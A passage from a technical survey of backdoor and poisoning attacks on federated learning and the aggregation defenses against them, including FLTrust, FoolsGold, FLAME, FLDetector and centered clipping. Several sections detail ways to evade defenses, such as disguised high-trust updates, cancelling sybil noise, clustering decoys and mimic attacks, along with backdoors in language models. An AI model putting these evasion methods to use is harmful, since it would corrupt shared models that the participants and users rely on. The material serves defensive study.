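| The same insult after one common word | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Skin-color phrase, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| One class of picture mislabeled (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 116 | 279 |
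| One class of picture mislabeled (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

Neurotoxin helped most with common words, which honest clients' training would otherwise overwrite quickly. Avoiding too many parameters shortens the backdoor's lifespan because it leaves little room for the backdoor. When the attack on the nationality phrases ran for 80 rounds, avoiding 5% of the parameters raised the lifespan from 44 to 197 rounds, while avoiding 45% cut it to 6. Neurotoxin hardly helped with GPT-2, a much larger language model, because the ordinary attack already worked so well on it.

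Random noise weakens Neurotoxin more than it weakens the ordinary attack, since the noise also disturbs the parameters that honest clients leave alone. In one test, noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13.

Most of these lifespans are short compared with a full training run. At the pace of Google's Japanese keyboard model, 67 rounds take less than a day and 154 take about two days. An attacker whose backdoor fades this quickly would have to insert it near the end of training to affect the released model.

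Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, obtained much longer lifespans by adapting the trigger itself. Their attacker imagines the worst case, in which the server knows the trigger $\delta$ and trains the model to ignore it. It simulates this on its own data to get a second model, $w'_t$, and looks for a trigger that works on both:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x \oplus \delta,\, \tilde{y};\, w_t) + \lambda\,\ell(x \oplus \delta,\, \tilde{y};\, w'_t)\right]$$

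Here $x \oplus \delta$ is a picture with the trigger, $\tilde{y}$ is the attacker's label, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second model. The attacker alternates between improving the trigger and updating $w'_t$ to resist it, then trains on pictures with the final trigger.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and let the attacker act only in the last 100 of 2,000 rounds. With one malicious client and norm bounding, the success rate was 99.75%, compared with at most 13.9% for four other attacks, including Neurotoxin. With five malicious clients, it was still above 80% after another 1,000 rounds of honest training.

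The simulated unlearning accounts for only part of this durability. With 20 malicious clients and plain averaging, the success rate after 1,000 rounds was 85% with it and 69% without it. Some of the success may come from weaknesses the model already had rather than from the planted backdoor, because the attacker chooses the trigger to fool the current model, as with an adversarial example. The attacker also has to add the trigger to each picture it wants misclassified, whereas an edge-case backdoor works on unmodified pictures.

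### Certified defenses

Each of these attacks got past defenses that had worked against earlier attacks. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a prediction. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides this guarantee by adding noise to the model. After each round, the server scales down the global model's parameters if their norm exceeds a limit $\rho_t$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. To classify an input after training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote.

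If the backdoor changes each poisoned example by less than a certain radius, the vote is the same as it would have been without the attack. For $f$ identical attackers among $n$ equally weighted clients, the radius is

$$\frac{n\,\sigma}{f\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,\beta\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2\prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma)-1\right)}}$$

The attackers poison a share $\beta$ of their examples, train for $\tau$ local steps with learning rate $\eta$, and scale their updates by $\gamma$. $L$ limits how much changing an example can change the gradient. The leading class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, and the runner-up gets at most $p_B$. The product runs over the rounds after the attack.

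The method has no fixed limit on the number of attackers, but doubling $f$ halves the radius. In the default test on MNIST, one of 20 clients was malicious and scaled its update by 10. For an input with $p_A = 0.7$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers turning one black pixel white but not two. A bright five-by-five-pixel square has a length of 5, so it falls outside the radius. In theory the radius grows with every honest round after the attack, but it barely grew in the experiments because $\rho_t/\sigma$ was at least 200, which made each factor in the product almost exactly 1.

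The proof requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks, and Xie, Chen and colleagues tested only logistic regression. The proof also assumes that all malicious clients attack once, in the same round, with scaled updates computed from poisoned data, so it does not cover arbitrary updates. The value of $L$ in the experiments accounts for changes to the pictures but not to their labels, although a backdoor needs both. Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could cover edge-case backdoors by treating the whole example as changed, but they did not test this.

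More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. In tests by Zhang, Jia and colleagues on CIFAR-10, raising $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered accuracy from 90% to 67%, and A3FL still succeeded when it had enough malicious clients. The tests used a neural network and only five noisy copies, so the results don't contradict the proof. Fang and Chen (2023) got a similar result with their own attack, which also optimizes the trigger. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, they found that the method could stop the attack only with noise that greatly reduced accuracy.

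Ensembles can guarantee that a prediction won't change under arbitrary malicious updates. *FLCert* (2022) divides the clients into separate groups, trains one global model per group, and lets the models vote on each input. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so $f$ malicious clients can change at most $f$ votes. The prediction is safe if the leading class is more than $2f$ votes ahead. With 100 groups and a vote of 80 to 10, it is safe against up to 34 malicious clients. An earlier version, *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), trains each model on a random subset of the clients. If each model uses 10 of 1,000 clients and 10 of the 1,000 are malicious, about 90% of the possible subsets contain no malicious clients.

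Each model learns from fewer clients, which lowers accuracy, and the server may have to train hundreds of models. The number of malicious clients must also stay below half the number of groups. If 1% of a million phones were malicious, the server would need more than 20,000 groups of at most 50 phones each. Ten hospitals could withstand four malicious members only if each trained alone and all ten models agreed. The guarantee is probably weakest for rare inputs, because models that have seen few similar examples are more likely to disagree, and a few attackers can change the result of a close vote.

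## Judging updates by a trusted dataset or by grouping clients

A server that can only compare clients' updates with one another needs an honest majority. If most clients are malicious, they can behave exactly like honest clients who hold different data, and the server can't tell from the updates which group is honest. Some defenses therefore give the server its own reference, usually a small set of clean examples. Others use only the updates but look for signs of an attack, such as clients whose updates are too similar to each other or a client whose updates are inconsistent with its earlier ones.

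### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train like an extra client. It holds a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and in each round computes its own update $\Delta_0$ from it. It then gives every client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and its own, with negative values set to zero:

$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_0\rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

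Finally, it rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, weighted by score:

$$F = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (2, 0). Two honest clients and two malicious ones send the following:

| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 3) | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
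| Honest | (4, −3) | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Malicious | (−100, 0) | 0 | ignored |
| Malicious | (60, 80) | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |

The plain average is (−8, 20). FLTrust gives about (1.49, 0.44), compared with (1.6, 0) from the honest clients alone. The first attacker has no influence because its update points away from the server's. The second attacker still shifts the second parameter, but its update's length of 100 gives it no extra influence.

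The rule has a useful property that doesn't depend on the number of attackers. As long as at least one score is positive,

$$\langle F, \Delta_0\rangle = \|\Delta_0\|^2\,\frac{\sum_i T_i^2}{\sum_i T_i} > 0,$$

so the aggregate always points within 90 degrees of the server's own update. Whether that helps depends on how close the server's update is to the true direction.

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the final model's error for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one training step per round, and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples, so it is very loose for a neural network and 100 root examples. It also relies on a weak lemma, which places the aggregate within $3\|\Delta_0 - g\| + 2\|g\|$ of the true gradient $g$, where $\Delta_0$ is the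 server's gradient. Even if $\Delta_0$ equaled $g$, the lemma would allow the aggregate to be $-g$.

The experiments provide stronger support. They covered five image datasets and one of smartphone motion data, with 100 root examples, 20% of clients malicious and every client participating in every round. Under untargeted attacks, FLTrust's error rate was never more than 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging had an error rate of 16% without an attack, while FLTrust had 18% without one and at most 20% under attack. The median's error rate reached 82% under attack. Scaled-up backdoors succeeded against FLTrust at most 3% of the time.

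The root data could not replace the clients. On MNIST with uneven data, a model trained only on the 100 root examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Removing the cut at zero from FLTrust's rule raised the error rate to 28% even with no attack. When the rescaling was removed instead, a scaled-up backdoor attack raised the error rate to 94%.

Cao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on their own rule, FLTrust, using the optimization framework of Fang and colleagues. The attacker knows every honest update and the server's update. It starts from the attack on the trimmed mean, tries a small random change to a malicious update, estimates from the result whether the change does more harm, and adjusts the update accordingly. FLTrust stayed about as accurate as plain averaging without an attack when 40 to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. The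 paper also gives a figure of 90% for MNIST with uneven data.

These shares are well above what Krum or the median can tolerate, but the attack's search was limited. It made 100 random adjustments to each malicious update in a space with more than 100,000 dimensions, where a random direction is almost perpendicular to the most harmful one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

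### Where the clean data comes from

Cao and colleagues suggest that a provider can collect 100 examples by hand. Google could ask employees to type on its keyboard, for instance, or a company could pay people to label digits. The cost is small, but the examples need to resemble the clients' data, which the provider cannot see. In the experiments, the researchers avoided this difficulty by taking the root examples from the clients' training data, then removing them from the clients.

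They did test one kind of mismatch, by taking a growing share of the root examples from a single class. The table gives error rates for two datasets with ten classes, where an unbiased share is 10%. "Worst attack" is the most damaging of the four untargeted attacks:

| Share from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
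| 10% | 4% | 4% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 5% | 89% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate bias in the root dataset does little harm. But with a 60% bias on MNIST, the model loses little accuracy until someone attacks, so an operator could not discover the problem by checking accuracy beforehand. Mouri and colleagues also found, on a dataset of purchases, that a biased root dataset made FLTrust less accurate and easier to attack.

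Real mismatches between the root set and clients' data can be harder to measure than a surplus of one class. Employees may write differently from customers, and one hospital's scans may differ from another's in ways nobody has labeled. A root set of 100 examples will also contain few of the rare inputs that edge-case backdoors target, so the server has little evidence about them.

The premise is easier to satisfy when the provider has already trained a model on its own data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider first trains an image classifier and keeps 1,000 of its clean training images as the root set. Clients then fine-tune only the last part of the classifier. If every client's score is zero, the server applies its own update. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server instead generates a dataset during training. This saves the work of collecting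 one, but the generated data must still resemble honest clients' data.

### Attacks that earn a high trust score

An attacker can pass FLTrust by sending an update that is partly useful. Honest updates contain a common part, which points toward a better model, and noise from each client's particular examples. Suppose the noise is three times as long as the common part, both in honest updates and in the server's. In a model with many parameters, unrelated noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between an honest update and the server's is about $1/(1 + 3^2) = 0.1$. A malicious client that could send only the common part would score $1/\sqrt{1+3^2} \approx 0.32$, about three times as much as an honest client.

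With that advantage, the attacker can add a harmful part three times as long as the common part and still score 0.1, the same as an honest client. If 20 of 100 clients do this in the same direction, the harmful part of the aggregate is 0.6 times as long as the useful part, while the honest clients' noise mostly cancels. The attacker needs only an estimate of the common part, which it can get without the root data by pooling its clients' data or using recent changes in the global model.

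*Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) reports this pattern in practice. Its method disguises existing attacks, and the disguised updates were as close in direction to the server's update as honest ones were, or closer, so FLTrust gave them more weight. Without the disguise, the same attacks often pointed more than 90 degrees away from the server's update and received no weight. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) presents Faker, an attack that multiplies each parameter of an honest model by its own positive factor. It chooses the factors to do as much damage as possible while keeping the similarity score acceptable. Faker has versions for FLTrust, Krum, norm bounding and FLAME.

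### One honest server and one honest client

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted data held by the server to test the clients' models directly. The server computes each model's loss on this data and splits the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering, starting from the lowest and the highest loss. It averages the models in the low-loss group and discards the rest. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, and in principle a single honest client is enough.

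This works because the server judges models by their loss on the trusted data, not by majority. The proof sketch covers the case in which the server keeps only the best model, whose loss cannot be higher than any honest client's. The actual algorithm splits the models by loss and averages the lower-loss group, and the attacker can influence where the split falls. Suppose two honest models have losses of 0.4 and 0.5 and a harmful one has a loss of 3. With no other attacker, the server would discard the harmful model. If a second attacker submits a model with a loss of 100, the clusters start at 0.4 and 100, and the harmful model joins the honest group.

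The tests did not include such decoys. Ten clients trained on digits, clothing or CIFAR-10, and the malicious ones independently flipped labels, reversed their updates or added noise. The method did better than the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum. It assumes that all clients take part in every round and hold similar data, because an honest client with unusual data may have a high loss on the server's examples. It is also unlikely to stop a backdoor, since a well-made backdoored model has a low loss on clean data.

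### FoolsGold

Without trusted data, the server needs some other way to tell an attacking majority from an honest one. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, proposed FoolsGold for attackers who join under many false identities, known as sybils. Its assumption is that sybils pursue the same goal and so send similar updates, while honest clients have different data and send more varied ones. Krum favors updates with close neighbors, while FoolsGold penalizes them:

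1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, because single updates are noisy.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every two clients' totals, giving more weight to parameters that matter for the model's output.
3. It reduces the similarity between an honest-looking client and a likely sybil. If client $i$'s highest similarity to anyone is $v_i$ and client $j$'s is a larger $v_j$, the server multiplies their similarity by $v_i/v_j$ when judging client $i$.
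4. It sets each client's weight to 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes them toward 0 or 1 with a logistic-type function.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.5 to one of them. Step 3 lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.5 × 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.26. With the default setting, and if some other client is not similar to any client, a similarity above about 0.62 gives a weight of 0 and a similarity below about 0.38 gives a weight of 1. The server therefore ignores both sybils and gives the honest client full weight.

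In the main digit experiment, each of ten honest clients held the examples of one digit. Under plain averaging, two sybils that labeled ones as sevens made the model classify 96.2% of ones as sevens. FoolsGold blocked the attack even with 990 sybils against ten honest clients. Larger groups of sybils are easier to detect because they produce more pairs of similar updates. A single attacker's updates don't resemble any other client's, and FoolsGold performed worst in that case. Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum set to $f = 1$. The combination stopped a lone attacker and five sybils at the same time.

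Sybils can also make their updates look different from each other. One sends its malicious update plus a random vector $\zeta$, and another sends its own malicious update minus $\zeta$. The two updates are dissimilar, but $\zeta$ cancels when the server adds them. This method defeated FoolsGold when the server compared all parameters, but failed when the server compared only the most important 10%, because noise in those parameters would also disturb the attack.

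In a second adaptive attack, each sybil tracks its similarity to the others and sends poisoned updates only while that similarity is below a threshold. Otherwise, it sends noise. At a threshold of 0.01, the attacker needed at least ten sybils for every honest client with opposing data. Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough sybils can succeed. Creating fake accounts may be easy, so FoolsGold makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. It also needs clients to return often enough to build up a history, and the phones that train Google's keyboard models don't.

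### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, return to the assumption that most clients are honest, but they do not expect to catch every malicious one. They combine a filter for models that point in unusual directions with clipping and noise for those that get through:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients' models.
2. It runs a clustering method called HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, and requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients. It discards everyone outside that cluster.
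3. It clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones. With an honest majority, the median cannot exceed the longest honest update.
4. It averages the results and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that median.

Nguyen and colleagues show that attackers can use decoys against a method that always forms two clusters. If one group plants a backdoor while another sends random models, the method may put the random models in one cluster and everyone else, including the backdoor attackers, in the other. The clustering method HDBSCAN addresses this problem because it can treat any number of different attackers as outliers. It also does not have to remove half the clients when nobody attacks.

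Filtering and clipping also reduce the noise needed to remove a backdoor. In a test on network traffic from household devices, 40 of 100 clients were malicious. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which lowered accuracy to 54%. After filtering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The accompanying proof is less convincing because it treats a differentially private model, one whose output hardly depends on any single example, as free of backdoors by definition. Its argument that filtering and clipping lower the necessary noise also covers only linear models.

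An attacker can get past the filter by closing the gap between honest and malicious models. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of 80 malicious clients, out of 200, a different share of poisoned data, between 5% and 20%. With the filter alone, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. The filter rejected no malicious clients, and only a third of those it accepted were honest, so it must have kept all 80 attackers and only about 40 of the 120 honest clients.

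The complete defense still reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero, so clipping and noise accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The task was easy, and the model kept 100% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the success rate of an edge-case backdoor from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy also fell from 84.3% to 79.3%. FLAME fails completely if most clients are malicious, because the largest cluster is then theirs.

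### EnCAgg

If the server knows that a few clients are honest, it can use them to identify which cluster to trust, even if that cluster isn't the largest. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows at least two such clients. It is designed for attackers who act honestly in some rounds and maliciously in others, so that the share of malicious clients keeps changing.

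The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most. It then groups them with DBSCAN, another density-based method, which joins points that lie within a given radius of each other. The server sets this radius from the distances between known honest clients and uses those clients' positions to identify the honest cluster. Attackers could form a chain of updates that starts near an honest one and leads far away, so the server accepts only cluster members within a set distance of a known honest client.

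Honest clients with unusual data may send updates that fall outside the cluster. The server therefore keeps isolated updates for a second check, in which a small neural network generates artificial points around the cluster's edge. If these points connect an isolated update to the cluster, the server includes that update in the average. It never includes the artificial points.

EnCAgg outperformed the defenses it was compared with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news-recommendation dataset, whether the share of malicious clients was low or high. Its important addition is a set of known honest clients, which serve much the same purpose as a root dataset. A group of hospitals might find it easier to vouch for two members than to collect representative data centrally. But an attacker who later compromises one of those members can influence which cluster is chosen.

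The projection can also hide an attack, because two updates that look close in two dimensions can differ greatly in the rest. The paper's worst-case bound on their squared distance contains the term $2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the variance along the second direction. For 100 clients and a million parameters, this term allows a distance of about 14,000 standard deviations. An attacker who knew the method could use a few decoys to create large variation in two harmless directions and hide the real attack in the others. Isolated decoys would also survive the first filter and distort the second projection. Zhang, Yang and colleagues assume that attackers do not know the aggregation method.

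### FLDetector

A client's own past can also provide a reference. FLDetector, as *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) describes it, predicts what each client should send next and removes clients that deviate too much. If the global model has moved from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, the prediction is

$$\hat{\Delta}_i^{\,t} = \Delta_i^{\,t-1} + H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here updates are gradients, and $H^t$ approximates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The server estimates it from stored changes in the global model and in past updates, using a standard method called L-BFGS. For example, suppose the model has one parameter, which has fallen by 0.1, the Hessian is 2 and a client's last gradient was 1.5. The server predicts that the client's next gradient will be 1.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.3, so the client stands out if it sends −5.

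The assumption is that malicious updates are inconsistent over time, and an attacker can avoid that. Suppose a malicious client adds the same harmful vector $b$ to its honest update in every round. The prediction then contains $b$ as well, because it starts from the client's previous update, and subtracting one from the other removes $b$ entirely:

$$(\Delta_i^{\,t} + b) - \left(\Delta_i^{\,t-1} + b + H^t(w_t - w_{t-1})\right) = \Delta_i^{\,t} - \hat{\Delta}_i^{\,t}$$

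The client looks exactly as consistent as an honest one. The server could still detect a very large $b$ by its length, but FLDetector's test would not.

*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) identifies two more weaknesses in FLDetector. FLDetector uses one Hessian for all clients, which fits badly when their data differ. It also averages each client's errors over past rounds, so a client that behaves well at first can start attacking without being detected immediately. The paper's alternative, FLANDERS, treats the updates as a time series and does not assume that the same clients attack in every round. It flagged all the malicious clients and no honest ones in every attack setting except one.

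*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) estimates a separate Hessian for each client instead of a shared one. This requires a history of updates from every client, which is feasible when clients are organizations but not when they are phones that contribute only two or three times. Storing ten past updates for each of 100 clients takes about 12 gigabytes for a model with 3 million parameters at four bytes each.

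Detecting malicious clients from their history also happens only after some malicious updates have entered the model. Removing the clients does not remove the effect of those updates, and the damaged model is a poor starting point for further training by the honest clients. The ideal remedy is to retrain from scratch without the attackers, but this takes as much work as the original training and has to begin again if the server later finds another malicious client.

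## When honest clients hold different data

Robust aggregation rules can ignore honest clients even when nobody attacks. Suppose seven honest clients send updates for one parameter, four of them +1 and three −1. Their average is about 0.14. The median and the geometric median are both 1, and Krum with $f = 2$ also picks 1, so three of the seven clients have no influence. If one client switched from +1 to −1, all three rules would return −1.

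Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same problem in training. They made a version of MNIST in which the most common digit was about 500 times as frequent as the rarest, sorted the examples by digit and gave each client one slice. With no attacker, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but Krum reached only 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. A model can score in the 80s by learning only the two or three most common digits. When each client held a random mixture of digits, all the rules exceeded 97%. Larger batches don't help, because they reduce the noise in a client's gradient but not the differences between clients.

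### The mimic attack

An attacker can exploit these differences without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, all malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. If two malicious clients join the seven in the example and copy a client that sends −1, five of the nine values are −1 and the median changes from 1 to −1. The plain average changes only from 0.14 to −0.11.

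A server cannot filter out the copies by inspecting them, because each is identical to an honest update. It could reject exact duplicates, but attackers could get around that by adding a little noise.

To choose a target, the attacker watches the honest updates for about one pass over the data and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then copies the client whose updates lie farthest along this direction. An attacker that can't see other clients' updates can't do this, but it could have all its clients send the update that one of them computed honestly, though it would have fewer targets to choose from.

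### Momentum and centered clipping

Robust rules can also give biased results when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. Taking the median of the clients' values underestimates the mean, however many clients take part.

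They also proved a lower bound on the error of any method without memory, meaning one whose result would stay the same if someone reshuffled the clients' names in every round. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all have this property. If a share $p$ of the clients is malicious, the honest gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ and the loss has curvature $\mu$, then on some problems such a method ends with an error of at least order $p\sigma^2/\mu$. The attackers hide a small shift in the noise, as in *A Little Is Enough*, and repeat it in every round. The theorem requires at least about 32 malicious clients for a run of 1,000 rounds.

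The remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum:

$$m_i^t = (1-\beta)\,g_i^t + \beta\, m_i^{t-1}$$

Random noise partly cancels in this average, but a constant shift does not. With $\beta = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to about 0.23, so a constant shift of 0.25 goes from a quarter of a standard deviation to slightly more than one. The attacker can choose a smaller shift to stay hidden, but a smaller shift does less damage.

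The server combines the momentum vectors by centered clipping. It starts from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's aggregate, and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

Norm bounding limits an update's length, while centered clipping limits its distance from $v$. In the seven-client example with $v = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, the server clips nothing and returns the exact average. If two malicious clients join and send −100 each, the server treats both values as −2. The result is −0.33, compared with −22.1 for the plain average. It still has the wrong sign, but the attackers cannot make it more negative in that round.

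One clipping step was usually enough in practice, and it takes about as much computation as plain averaging. The proof covers at most 10% malicious clients. It bounds the squared error by $4000\,p\rho^2$ plus a term for a poor starting point, where $p$ is the share of malicious clients and $\rho^2$ limits the average squared distance between two honest vectors. With 10% malicious clients, the first term is $400\rho^2$, far more than the squared error the server would expect from using one random honest client's vector. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize the constant, so the proof mainly shows how the error shrinks as the share of malicious clients falls.

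Tests of the method on CIFAR-10 used 25 clients, of which five were malicious in most attacks and 11 under inner product manipulation. Momentum generally helped every aggregation rule. Centered clipping did best in almost every test, and under the *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation attacks it performed nearly as well as training without attackers. But momentum requires the same clients to take part often, which phones seldom do.

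### Bucketing

Momentum removes noise within each client but leaves the differences between clients. Bucketing reduces those differences by mixing updates before the robust rule sees them:

1. The server shuffles the clients at random.
2. It divides them into groups of $s$ and averages the updates in each group.
3. It applies Krum, the median or another rule to the group averages.

The shuffle changes every round, so every honest client contributes over time. Averaging in groups of $s$ divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$, but one malicious client contaminates its whole group, so the share of contaminated groups can be up to about $s$ times the share of malicious clients. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, pairing produces 13 groups, and up to five can be contaminated. Groups of three would produce only nine, so the five attackers could contaminate a majority.

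The table shows accuracy on MNIST with and without bucketing in pairs. In the columns for the mimic attack, five of 25 clients were malicious, and the digits were equally common overall but unevenly divided among clients. Plain averaging is less accurate in those columns because training was shorter.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
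| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Plain averaging withstands the mimic attack because the malicious clients, a fifth of the total, can only give one honest client extra weight. Centered clipping does nearly as well against this attack and also limits huge updates, which averaging does not, so Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. But the operator must choose the clipping radius $\tau$, and the right value depends on how much honest updates differ.

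The proofs for bucketing hold when up to half of the groups are contaminated for the median and geometric median, but only when less than a quarter are contaminated for Krum. The experiment with Krum fell outside this limit. Krum is harder to analyze because the update it picks depends on the noise in all the others. Karimireddy and colleagues say the original proof overlooked this dependence.

### Nearest-neighbor mixing

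Bucketing depends on how the random shuffle groups the clients. If malicious clients land in separate groups, they contaminate as many groups as possible. *Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with a fixed procedure, nearest-neighbor mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results.

In the seven-client example with $f = 2$, each client that sent +1 gets the average of four +1s and one −1, which is 0.6. Each client that sent −1 gets the average of three −1s and two +1s, which is −0.2. The median of the mixed values is 0.6, which is closer to the true average of 0.14 than the original median of 1 was.

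If a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ (the factor that limits its squared error relative to the variance of the honest updates), mixing gives a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

This is a large improvement when there are few attackers. With one malicious client among 100, Krum's upper bound falls from about 5.9 to 0.56. With ten, the bound rises from 6.56 to 6.72, so the theorem guarantees no improvement.

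The experiments show a clearer benefit. Four of 17 clients were malicious, the clients held very different mixtures of digits, and the attackers tried five attacks, including mimic. The table gives each rule's accuracy under whichever attack hurt it most, compared with 98.0% without an attack:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
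| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

These figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate. Mixing also requires comparing every pair of updates, which takes as much computation as Krum.

### Why some error always remains

No aggregation rule can remove the problem completely. To state the limit, let $\bar{F}$ be the average loss of the honest clients, and suppose their gradients differ by at most $G$ in the following sense, for every model $w$:

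$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla \bar{F}(w)\|^2 \le G^2$$

The argument compares two situations in which the server receives the same gradients. Let $p = f/n$ be the largest possible share of malicious clients, and let the model have one parameter, $w$. In both situations, a share $p$ of the clients reports gradients of the loss $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2 - \frac{G}{\sqrt{p}}\,w$, while the rest report gradients of $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2$.

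- In the first situation, everyone is honest and the minority simply has unusual data. The gradient of the average loss is $\mu w - G\sqrt{p}$. The clients' gradients have variance $G^2(1-p)$, so they satisfy the condition.
- In the second situation, the minority is malicious and has invented its loss. The honest clients all agree, and the gradient of their average loss is $\mu w$.

The server receives the same messages both times, so it must produce the same model $w$. The two gradients differ by $G\sqrt{p}$ whatever $w$ is. At least one of them must therefore have a length of $G\sqrt{p}/2$ or more, which gives

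$$\|\nabla \bar{F}(w)\|^2 \ge \frac{pG^2}{4}$$

in at least one of the two situations. For example, if $\mu = G = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, the best model is about 0.32 in the first situation and 0 in the second. A server that wants to limit its worst error can do no better than 0.16. Longer training does not help. The argument assumes that the server learns about the data only from the clients, so it doesn't apply to a server with trustworthy data of its own.

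Nearest-neighbor mixing combined with a standard rule achieves an error of this order, $G^2 f/n$, so the bound can be improved by at most a constant factor.

A large neural network may be able to fit every honest client's data at once, in which case all honest gradients vanish at the same model. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if the variance of the honest gradients is at most $B^2\|\nabla\bar{F}(w)\|^2$, training can reach a point where the gradient is zero despite the attackers, because honest clients agree more and more as training proceeds. The theorem requires $B^2 < 1/(60cp)$, where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule and $p$ is the fraction of malicious clients. Even with $c = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, honest gradients could differ from their average by only about 40% of its length. In the paper's experiments, larger networks had smaller values of $B^2$.

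### A breakdown point below one half

A fixed limit $G$ on the differences is unrealistic for some very simple models. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from least-squares regression in which one client has the loss $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ and another has a constant loss. Their gradients are $w$ and 0, with a variance of $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed limit once $w$ is large enough. They therefore let the differences grow with the average gradient:

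$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla \bar{F}(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla \bar{F}(w)\|^2$$

The example satisfies this with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$, since the average gradient is $w/2$.

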